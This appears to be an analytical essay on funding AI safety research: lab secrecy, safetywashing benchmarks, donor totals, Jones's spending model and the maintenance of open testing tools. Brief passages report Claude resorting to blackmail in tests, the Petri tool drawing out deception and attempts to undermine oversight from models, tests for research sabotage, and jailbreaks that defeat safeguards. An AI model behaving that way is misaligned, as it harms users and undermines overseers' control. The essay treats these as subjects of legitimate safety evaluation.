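The best-known evidence concerns Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that the company had made it harder for its researchers to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reports that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. These rules apply to generative AI in general, so they show that the company guards commercially valuable research, but not that it withholds safety findings in particular.

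The newspaper also reported decisions more closely related to safety. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the company held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Commercial advantage explains the first decision better than the second, since bad news about a rival should help Google. DeepMind replied that the rules tell researchers early on what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to *Shifting Tides*, a summary on Joshua Berkowitz's personal website.

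The evidence on OpenAI comes from individual accounts, which conflict. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety and that most of their work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said it had published most of its research on extinction risk, but that he might be better than most at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance to publishing such work on several projects. A former policy researcher said it was much harder to publish work that identified a problem without offering a solution, which fits the publicity motive.

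According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, an Anthropic researcher said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if doing so hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. In 2025 another Anthropic researcher said that researchers were generally free to publish but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. One commenter complained that the press attacked Anthropic for being open after it released tests in which its Claude model resorted to blackmail.

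These are a few people's recollections, some anonymous, and one author chose most of them. They make it likely that each company keeps some safety research private, but cannot show how much or why.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used an AI model to classify every paper accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 107 had an author from Google DeepMind, 74 from OpenAI and 51 from Anthropic. All three companies publish safety research regularly, but outsiders don't know how many more papers they could have published.

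A similar exercise, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, sorted the titles on the companies' own websites and found that safety's share had risen at OpenAI and fallen at Anthropic. A reader pointed out that it had missed a separate Anthropic site for alignment research. Another commenter thought that companies rarely publish what improves their best models but often do publish commercially useful safety work.

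Companies' choice of research topics fits the idea that they study what helps their products. In *Real-world gaps in AI governance research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026) examined 1,178 papers on AI risk and reliability from five companies and six universities. They found that companies increasingly concentrate their research on aligning and testing models before release, and give less attention to problems that arise once people are using them.

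Companies also publish test results for particular models, but some have fallen short of their promises to do so. In August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over its late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), Meta's document for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, and OpenAI decided not to publish a technical safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". According to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), researchers in most of machine learning disclose more when a claim matters more, but in frontier safety the opposite is often true.

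The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) suggests that companies differ widely in how much information they share. Its panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral grades between D+ and D−. The grade covers practices such as disclosing a model's instructions, reporting incidents and engaging with regulators, so it only indirectly measures whether a company publishes its research.

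Rival companies also work together in public. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models that year, partly to show that competing laboratories could cooperate. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic also wrote a paper with Geoffrey Hinton and others on the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI would rapidly improve itself. Two of its authors told Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that companies had often not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally.

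These joint projects are good evidence that rivals will share warnings, priorities and test results. They are weaker evidence that rivals will share methods, because a company can sign a list of research priorities without revealing anything a competitor could use.

### Crash data at self-driving car companies

Better evidence of safety hoarding comes from the self-driving car industry. In 2023, for *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people who worked with crash and near-crash records at twelve organisations developing these cars. All of them saw the benefits of sharing such records. One complained that test cars in the San Francisco Bay Area kept collecting the same data.

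But the interviewees also regarded the data as their companies' property and a source of competitive advantage. They worried that the records would reveal how their companies defined danger, how they built their AI systems, where their cars failed and who might be liable. They worried less about privacy, since companies already blurred the faces of people on the street. One firm employed 600 to 700 people to label its data. An interviewee called data "the new gold", because whoever finds the solutions first gets to market first.

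In the notation above, $K$ is large, so these companies do the work without outside money, but society loses the use of the results. None of the interviewees used crash data from outside sources to design their cars. A grant for collecting more data would mostly replace the companies' own spending, while paying them to release data, or requiring it by law, could help everyone. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest sharing descriptions of dangerous road situations without sharing the systems that handle them.

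Twelve people found through the researchers' professional contacts cannot represent a whole industry, and they described attitudes more than documented decisions. Self-driving car companies also have more reason than chatbot companies to keep safety findings to themselves, because they cannot put their cars on the road until they have shown that the cars are safe. AI companies might have the same incentive if regulators demanded similar proof from them.

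### Safety research that companies pay for anyway

Commercially valuable safety work needs no subsidy. Learning from human feedback, for example, is a safety technique that also made chatbots more useful to customers. If an improvement to the method costs $10 million and would raise a company's profits by $30 million, the company will do the work without a grant. If a foundation gives it the $10 million anyway, the company can do the same work and spend its own $10 million on something else, perhaps on making its models more capable.

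This reasoning applies only when a company expects to profit from the research. In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, the commercial value of human feedback was much less clear, and a grant might well have made a difference. The method's success also funded more research into capable models, which makes it hard to judge whether it made the world safer overall. Funders therefore need a way to tell, at the time, whether research makes models safer or mainly makes them better products.

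### When safety scores measure general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether models do better on safety tests simply because they are more capable in general. If so, a company could build a larger model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call "safetywashing".

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This gave each model a single capability score:

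$$\text{capability score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

Here $B$ is the table of test results, with every test put on the same scale, and $PC_1$ holds the weights. The capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. The researchers then compared each model's rank on this score with its rank on each safety test, where a higher score always meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The researchers treated any correlation below 40% as low.

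| What the safety test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Answering questions that are hard for people to check | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Avoiding social bias in ambiguous cases | BBQ | −37.3% |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
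| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests were closely correlated with general ability. A test's design could matter as much as its subject. For example, two measures of calibration gave very different results. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure, had a correlation of 95.5% with general accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

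The Brier score is the sum of the calibration error and a term that depends on accuracy. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always says it is 90% sure, and another is right 60% of the time and always says 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the accuracy term, $p(1-p)$, is 0.09 for the first and 0.24 for the second. A lower score is better, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated.

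A high correlation between scores on a safety test and general capability suggests that companies will probably improve the property being tested anyway as they build better models. That does not make the property unimportant, because a truthful model is useful however it became truthful. A low correlation does not show that a test is any good. Ren and colleagues also conclude that theoretical work on alignment is a counterproductive guide for safety research, which goes well beyond what correlations between test scores can show.

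"Safetywashing" recommended that designers of new safety tests report how closely the results track general ability, and that companies stop presenting highly correlated scores as progress on safety. Its exact figures are now out of date. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, the best models were increasingly scoring near the maximum on tests of general ability, so anyone repeating the experiment would need harder ones. The institute still uses four groups of safety benchmarks in its grades.

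Published safety research has also shifted since 2020 towards problems that companies face when they sell products, although Ren and colleagues' paper is unlikely to be the main cause. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), work on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Over the same period, agent foundations, the theoretical study of how AI agents reason and pursue goals, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. The 2020 figures are uncertain because there were so few safety papers then, and the spread of chatbots explains much of the change.

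### A test for underfunded research

The gains $K$ and $P$, the cost $C$ and the benefit to society $B$ together show where a subsidy could help.

| Situation | What companies do | What outside money could add |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing pays best, and covers the cost | Do the research and share it | Little |
| Secrecy pays best, and covers the cost | Do the research and hoard it | Release of the findings |
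| Neither covers the cost, but $B$ exceeds $C$ | Leave it undone | The research itself |
| $C$ exceeds $B$ | Leave it undone | Nothing worth its cost |

Only research in the third row is underfunded. Research in the second row needs a different remedy, such as tax breaks that make up for the losses from publishing. Findings that would help attackers should stay confidential whichever row they fall in.

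A funder cannot observe $K$ or $P$ directly, but it can ask whether customers would notice the improvement in an ordinary trial, whether the result would improve anyway as models become more capable, and whether an accident would embarrass the company that caused it. If the answer to any of these is yes, a company probably has its own reasons to pay for the research.

Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, doesn't improve with general ability, so it passes the test that Ren and colleagues proposed. But that test alone isn't enough to identify underprovided research. Companies have strong reasons to prevent jailbreaks, which can embarrass them publicly. The conference count included 286 papers on red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find weaknesses) and 298 on resisting attacks.

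Research on how multiple AI systems behave together is a more promising candidate, with 45 papers in the same count, as is deliberately creating misbehaving models to test remedies on, with five. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues identified both as areas that companies were likely to neglect. The risks from interacting systems fall partly on people who are not customers of any AI company, and there is no market for models built to misbehave.

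A low count of formal publications on a safety topic is only a reason to look more closely, because researchers may publish the work on blogs or as preprints, companies may do it in private, or it may not be worth doing. A list of safety projects that a company's own researchers proposed and its managers rejected would be better evidence. A funder could ask for this list before giving the company any money, then offer to pay for a project on it only if the company agreed to publish the result.

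## How much is spent on AI safety research and how much would be justified

Estimating the total shortfall in AI safety research funding requires comparing current spending with the amount that would be justified. Counts of current spending leave out most of what AI companies spend on their own safety research. The best-known estimate of justified spending, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, depends on an assumption about how much each dollar reduces risk.

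### What outside funders give

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants, lists the main donors, with figures up to 1 November. The amounts listed add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. The next largest donors in 2026 are the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, with $250 million, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, with $200 million.

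*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) put worldwide AI safety spending in 2024 at just over $100 million. (An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten.) That is probably too low. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives mostly to AI safety, gave $41 million that year, and Longview directed up to about $30 million. The estimate would leave only about $30 million for Coefficient and everyone else.

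The totals include spending on work other than research and on causes other than AI. Coefficient's $1 billion is its 2026 budget for catastrophic risks of every kind. Donors also pay for policy work, training courses and career changes. For 2025, Coefficient reported committing $351 million to technical safety, security and building the field, which is less than Manifund's figure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $35 million for 2025 covers all its causes, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* put AI's share at about 86%. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate. The foundation had not published a list of these grants by November, and the programme also covers defence against biological and cyber attacks.

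Other errors make the totals too low. Coefficient's public database omits some of its largest grants, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* thought the database might lack as much as half of Coefficient's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Manifund's larger database, *Trace*, covered $2.8 billion of grants when *Announcing Trace* introduced it in August 2026, and $3.5 billion by November. But AI assigns most of its subject labels, and its compilers guess the totals for funds that don't report their donations.

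Some money appears twice. Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants. Another fund gives partly through Manifund, and Lightcone Commons is a new pooled fund with several overlapping donors. Leaving out BlueDot, Manifund and Lightcone Commons would lower the 2026 total by only $64 million, or about 3%.

Pooled industry funds are much smaller. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* began in October 2023 with just over $10 million and paid out most of its money in 2024 and 2025. Its backers include Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt Sciences, which is also on Manifund's list, so adding the fund to the foundations' total could count some gifts twice. Companies also give directly. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing that it valued at $250 million over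 five years for research in Britain.

| Source of money | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations and private donors | Probably well over $100 million | About $566 million | About $1.85 billion expected |
| Frontier Model Forum's pool | Part of a fund of just over $10 million | Part of the same fund | No new grants by November |
| Governments | Not in Manifund's total | Not in Manifund's total | Not in Manifund's total |
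| Companies' own safety teams | Not in Manifund's total | Not in Manifund's total | Not in Manifund's total |

Governments fund safety research, sometimes jointly with donors and companies. The UK's Alignment Project, for example, is a joint fund of more than £27 million. AI companies' spending on their own safety research could matter more. If one developer employed 300 safety researchers at $1 million each per year in pay and computing, it would spend $300 million, nearly twice what all the donors on Manifund's list except Coefficient gave in 2025.

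### The safety share of research papers

Counting papers captures some of the work that these totals miss. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found that safety papers made up 4.2% of accepted papers at three conferences in 2024 and 6.1% in 2025. At the first two of those conferences in 2026, the share was 8.3% (999 of 11,979 papers). *Whose Safety?* covered ten conferences and found a similar share, 6.4%, for 2025.

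A broader definition of safety research gives a higher share of papers and much slower growth. *Brainrot* (2026) counted about 12% of papers at leading conferences in 2025 as safety research, up by a third from about 9% in 2022. Under the narrower definition, the share was only 1.0% in 2022 but grew sixfold over the same three years.

The share of papers is a poor guide to the share of money, because a theoretical paper may need only a researcher's time while another needs expensive computing. But the papers show that donors' totals leave out a good deal of spending. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with full text available, only 150 had an identifiable link to a known safety organisation or funder. Ordinary university budgets and general research grants probably paid for many of the others.

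### Jones's model of how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts with a comparison to the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Many AI researchers think the risk of human extinction from AI is at least that large. In a survey Jones cites, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

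US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. How much spending this would justify depends on how much of the risk the money would remove.

In the model, one person stands for the whole country and has an income $y$ to divide between consumption $c$ and mitigation $x$, meaning anything that lowers the risk. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability $\delta(x)$, which falls as $x$ rises. The person chooses $x$ to get the largest value of

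$$u(c) + (1-\delta(x))\,\beta V \quad \text{where} \quad c + x = y$$

Here $u(c)$ is the satisfaction from consuming now, $V$ is the value of all future life, and $\beta$ makes the future count slightly less than the present. Spending should rise until the last dollar is worth as much in safety as it would have been in consumption:

$$u'(c) = -\delta'(x)\,\beta V$$

This is the first-order condition. The left side is the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar would buy, multiplied by the value of the future. Multiplying both sides by $x$ and dividing by $c\,u'(c)$ gives a more useful form, in which $s$ is the share of income that goes to mitigation:

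$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times \frac{\beta V}{u'(c)\,c}$$

The first factor, $\eta$, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thought 0.01 a plausible minimum, so that 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. The second is the risk itself, for which he used 1%. The third is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Dividing $10 million by the $56,000 that the average American consumes in a year gives about 180. Together they give

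$$0.01 \times 1\% \times 180 = 1.8\%$$

This rough formula gives a positive answer for any positive inputs, so it cannot show when spending would be wasted. For the full model, Jones assumed a particular relationship between spending and risk:

$$\delta(x) = (1-\phi)\,\delta_0 + \phi\,\delta_0\, e^{-\alpha N x}$$

Without spending, the risk is $\delta_0$, and unlimited spending can remove only a fraction $\phi$ of it. $N$ is the number of people, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the risk falls as they spend more. To choose $\alpha$, Jones asked what fraction $\xi$ of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on reducing it.

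| Parameter | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending, $\delta_0$ | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove, $\phi$ | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of that removed by one year's GDP, $\xi$ | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the danger arrives, $T$ | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| How fast extra consumption loses its value, $\theta$ | 2 | Fixed |
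| Discount on the future, per year | 1% | Fixed |
| Weight on future generations | 0 | 0 |

With $\theta = 2$, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who consumes twice as much. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Under these assumptions, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, the same figure as in Jones's January 2025 draft.

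| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
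| Some weight on future generations | 29.5 | 0.56% |

More effective safety research does not always justify more spending. If spending a year's GDP on it removed 80% of the removable risk, less money would be needed.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from the ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. Raising the maximum initial risk from 2% to 10% lifted the average to 20.7% and cut the share of zeros to 12.8%. These results depend on the ranges Jones chose as much as on the facts about AI. For example, the ranges imply that spending a year's GDP on safety would remove more than a fifth of the removable risk in four-fifths of the runs.

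Jones's wording became more cautious between versions. In January 2025, Jones wrote that spending at least 1.8% of GDP was "likely optimal", and in March that it "could be optimal". The published chapter places the danger in the next "decade or two" instead of the next decade, but keeps the main conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios.

### When the best spending is zero

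Zero is the right answer when even the first dollar buys less safety than it costs. Jones's approximate test for this is

$$\xi \times T \times W < 1$$

where $W$ is the value of removing all the removable risk, as a share of one year's GDP. At the baseline $W$ is 60%, so the left side is $0.5 \times 10 \times 0.6 = 3$, and spending is worthwhile. If the initial risk were 0.1%, the left side would be 0.3 and the best spending zero. It would also be zero if money could remove only a fifth as much of the risk as in the baseline.

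The $T$ in this test appears to be a mistake. At the baseline, eliminating the risk is worth 60% of a year's GDP, and spending a year's GDP halves the risk, so the benefit is 30% of the cost. Jones multiplies by ten because the spending continues for ten years, but the cost continues for ten years too. The full recommendation has the same problem. Spending 15.8% of GDP for a decade costs each person about $134,000 and lowers their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

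When all ten years of cost are counted, optimal spending under the baseline assumptions falls to zero. This does not overturn the general argument, because the result is very sensitive to the assumed risk. With an initial risk of 5%, the lower of the two survey medians, and no other changes, optimal spending in the corrected model is about 8% of GDP a year. The same correction reduces the rough estimate of 1.8% to about 0.2% a year, or some $56 billion.

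### Criticisms of the inputs

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questioned the 0.01 figure for effectiveness in his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* He also doubted the survey of AI researchers, because people tend to misjudge small probabilities and their answers depend on how the question is framed. He compared AI with climate change, where the dangers are more predictable and the United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% on mitigation and prevention. But a planner who is unsure of the odds might reasonably prepare for worse ones, which would justify spending more.

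In *Existential AI risk*, Judith Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest significantly more, but doubts that the value governments put on single lives shows what they would pay to prevent extinction. As a test, she roughly calculates that the United States halved the risk from asteroids by spending $3 billion, which implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life. Jones's benchmark for the same ten-year horizon is $7.5 million.

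The gap has at least two explanations. People may care less about extinction than the sum of individual deaths implies, in which case Jones's benchmark is too high. Or they may find tiny probabilities hard to grasp, in which case governments spend too little on asteroids as well. Jones's supporters think the second is more likely, because 60% of Americans in a 2023 survey wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA.

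Chevalier also notes that most countries spend almost nothing on asteroid defence and rely on the United States and Europe. Countries can free-ride on AI safety just as companies do. A national calculation like Jones's counts only the lives of a country's own citizens, so even a government that followed it would spend less than is justified globally.

Shulman and Thornley also argue, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even without giving special weight to future generations.

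### Is safety underfunded a thousandfold?

Impatient_Longtermist compared Jones's range with the $100 million estimate for 2024. The writer took the range as 1% to 8% of GDP, or $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, and concluded that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. The upper sum is too low, since 8% of GDP would be about $2.3 trillion. The larger problem is that spending on AI safety research has risen since 2024. The ratios below assume Jones's results are correct and use a GDP of $31 trillion.

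| Justified spending a year | Multiple of 2025 donations | Multiple of 2026 donations |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP | 180 | 54 |
| $310 billion, 1% of GDP | 550 | 170 |
| $2.5 trillion, the simulations' average | 4,400 | 1,400 |

The first row comes from Jones's August 2025 slides, which describe spending of $100 billion as "straightforward to justify". The multiples would be lower still if current spending included companies' own safety work, government programmes and university research as well as donations.

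Jones's estimate also covers more than safety research, because he counts as mitigation anything that reduces the risk, such as developing AI more slowly or building only narrow systems for tasks like medical research. The 4% of GDP lost to Covid was mostly output that people did not produce, and slowing AI would also reduce output. If a tenth of the $310 billion went to research, the research budget would be 17 times the expected donations for 2026. Lashkari doubts that mitigation can be separated from the pace of AI development. He put total US investment in AI at the time at about 1% of GDP, the same as Jones's minimum for mitigation.

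In Jones's formula, risk can only fall as spending rises, so the model does not show that more money would work in practice. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* asked how much risk a dollar removes, and feared that $100 billion a year might do more harm than good. People in the field already accuse one another of making the danger worse.

Another commenter objected that some health charities save a life for about $5,000, while Jones values a life at about 2,000 times that much. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was using the standard American agencies already apply to American lives. This reply is more convincing for a government choosing between domestic programmes than for a donor who could give anywhere.

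In his slides, Jones calls the $100,000 calculation "incomplete so far" because it leaves out how effective mitigation is, and the model uses assumed values for this. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said he couldn't give an exact figure, but "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

Even a correct long-run total would not show how much to spend next year, because that also depends on how much money grantmakers can handle. The donors on Manifund's list employ the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff on AI safety. At the expected level of giving, each staff member handles about $13 million a year. Each would have to handle about $2.2 billion to distribute $310 billion. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026 gave out $63 million, at least twice what it had planned, and its organisers admitted to confusion and delays. Much of a sudden increase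 in funding could also go into higher salaries.

Donations may nevertheless grow quickly. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a July 2026 forecast, puts future giving to AI safety, strictly defined, at about $6.8 billion a year. Nearly all of it would come from the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the wealth of Anthropic's founders, so the forecast depends on when they can sell their shares and how much they choose to give.

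## Open safety tools and the cost of maintaining them

Even a funder who is unsure how much AI safety research is worth in total can recognise work that nobody has a private reason to support. Open safety tools are the clearest case. They include software, datasets, tests and models that anyone may use for free to make AI systems safer or to check how safe they are. These tools cost a lot to build and almost nothing to copy, and maintaining them costs money for as long as people rely on them.

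Users can free-ride on the upkeep of an open safety tool, as neighbours can on a street lamp. If the upkeep costs £360,000 a year and saves each of thirty organisations £30,000, it is well worth paying for, but none of them will pay for it alone. Charging for the tool would turn away people who could have used it at almost no extra cost.

Extra users take up maintainers' time, however, because someone has to read their fault reports, feature requests and proposed changes. That time can run out, even though one person's use of the code leaves no less of the code for anyone else.

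### Inspect, a government tool

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models. In May 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it released its testing toolkit, Inspect, as open-source software. Researchers can use Inspect to give a model a series of tasks, score the results, compare models and log what happened.

Inspect now has more than 240 contributors, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, dropped its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect. METR, another testing organisation, built its platform on Inspect. AISI released *inspect-ai 0.3.224* on 20 May 2026 and *inspect-ai 0.3.271* on 26 September. If AISI skipped no version numbers, it released a new version about every three days.

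The tests are harder to maintain than the toolkit. Inspect Evals is a companion collection of ready-made tests that Arcadia Impact maintained under contract to AISI. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the work on the first 70 or so. Researchers often publish a test with poor documentation, so contributors rewrite it, run leading models on it and check that the scores fall within 5% of the published ones. The scores often disagree because the original researchers left out details such as the model's settings. A full run can be expensive, so contributors often use a random sample, which may miss rare but important cases. When someone changes a test, someone else has to repeat the manual checks.

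A test can also break when its own code hasn't changed. Some tests stopped working when a widely used library for loading datasets moved to a new version. Other updates like this can change a test's results without anyone noticing.

AISI paid for the upkeep, and Coefficient Giving helped pay for organising volunteers. In 2025 the maintainers asked AISI for enough money to grow from 1.5 full-time staff to three. According to their appeal on Manifund, budget limits and a new tax charge left them with 1.2, on a three-month contract worth £53,000. They expected to have about two-thirds of the engineering time they needed to answer most users on schedule.

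They asked donors for another $50,000, which would bring the three-month budget to £90,000 and pay for three staff. Individual grantmakers on Manifund provided the money, and two of them wrote that a larger funder should take over. At that rate the upkeep costs £360,000 a year, about 0.05% of Coefficient Giving's 2026 budget for catastrophic risks. The field had enough money, but no large funder had taken responsibility for the upkeep. Inspect itself has had a similar problem. One contributor asked Manifund donors for $10,000 to cover a single month while he looked for long-term funding.

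On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting new tests into its own code. By then it held more than 120, and its *About the Register* explains that maintaining quality and compatibility in a single package "was not sustainable". Inspect Evals now lists new tests that authors keep in their own repositories. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, is the current maintainer according to its *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, and accepts code only from people it has approved in advance. The change reduces central maintenance costs by passing upkeep to the tests' authors, who, as the Manifund appeal had pointed out, have little incentive to do it.

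### Petri, ROOST and open filter models

Anthropic paid for Petri, a tool for testing AI models that it released in October 2025. An "auditor" model invents situations that might lead the model under test to deceive people or help with something harmful, and a "judge" model scores the conversations. In the first trial, Anthropic ran Petri on 14 leading models and drew out deception and attempts to undermine human oversight. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

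In 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit whose founder, JJ Allaire, created Inspect. Anthropic did not say in its announcement who would pay for maintenance. Building Petri probably needed no subsidy, because Anthropic had to test its own models anyway. Anthropic has less reason to keep adapting the tool for its competitors, so outside money is more likely to make a difference now.

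Companies and foundations fund ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that provides free tools for keeping people safe online, especially children. Alphabet, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord were among its backers when it launched in February 2025. Bloomberg's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) reports that it had raised more than $27 million, while François's *Launching ROOST* gives $28 million.

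ROOST has saved some development costs by taking over tools that companies had already built. Discord donated Osprey, which detects coordinated abuse, and ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* lists Bluesky, Discord and Matrix as users. ROOST used philanthropic donations to buy the technology for its other main tool, Coop, from a start-up called Cove. Coop sends suspicious material to human reviewers and reports child sexual abuse material to the American clearinghouse for such reports. In ROOST's product announcement, *Coop 1.0*, an unnamed company with tens of millions of users estimates that Coop cut its yearly spending on safety tools by about 95%. This is one customer's estimate, but a saving anywhere near that size would leave the company well able to contribute to Coop's upkeep. ROOST's tools mostly deal with what people post online, although the services they are meant to protect include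 AI companions.

Developers also release open filter models, which judge whether a message breaks a rule. A company's own filter usually fits one product too closely to be much use elsewhere. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025 with ROOST as a partner, avoids this problem by letting each user write the rules. According to François's *ROOST in Review* (2025), Roblox is publishing filters for voice chat and for language models, and IBM is also contributing filters. There is less evidence of use than for Inspect, though companies tried gpt-oss-safeguard at a child-safety hackathon described in Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026).

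Filter models have different running costs from ordinary software. Each user pays for computing every time the model reads a message. Nobody can repair a trained model line by line, so when people find ways around it, someone has to retrain or replace it. The developer usually decides whether that happens.

### What Heartbleed revealed

These safety tools are too new to show the effects of years of neglect. OpenSSL, the free software that encrypts much of the traffic between websites and their visitors, had already been neglected for years by 2014. A flaw in it called Heartbleed, which let attackers read passwords and the secret keys that protect a site, became public on 7 April that year. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that the flaw exposed between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted websites.

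OpenSSL was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. ACM Queue calculated that this would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time, for a codebase of more than half a million lines. Walden writes that the project had no full-time developers. Steve Marquess, who ran its foundation, counted one full-time employee and said it needed half a dozen, according to ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*. In the days after Heartbleed was disclosed, donors gave about $9,000. Most were individuals, not the companies whose businesses relied on the software.

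On 24 April the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open software, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative (CII). A dozen companies each pledged $100,000 a year for three years, according to Government Technology. By the end of May the total was $5.4 million, as Kerner (2014) reported in *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million*.

The Linux Foundation (2014) used the money to hire two full-time OpenSSL developers and commission a security audit. It also supported the software that synchronises computers' clocks, and OpenSSH, which secures remote logins. In early 2015 it gave $60,000 to Werner Koch, who was going broke while running the email-encryption project GnuPG.

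Walden measured what happened to OpenSSL by comparing monthly trends in its code and activity before and after the crisis.

| | Before Heartbleed | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time paid developers | None | Four by December 2014 |
| Changes to the code per month | 46 | 169 |
| People contributing code per month | 7 | 21 |
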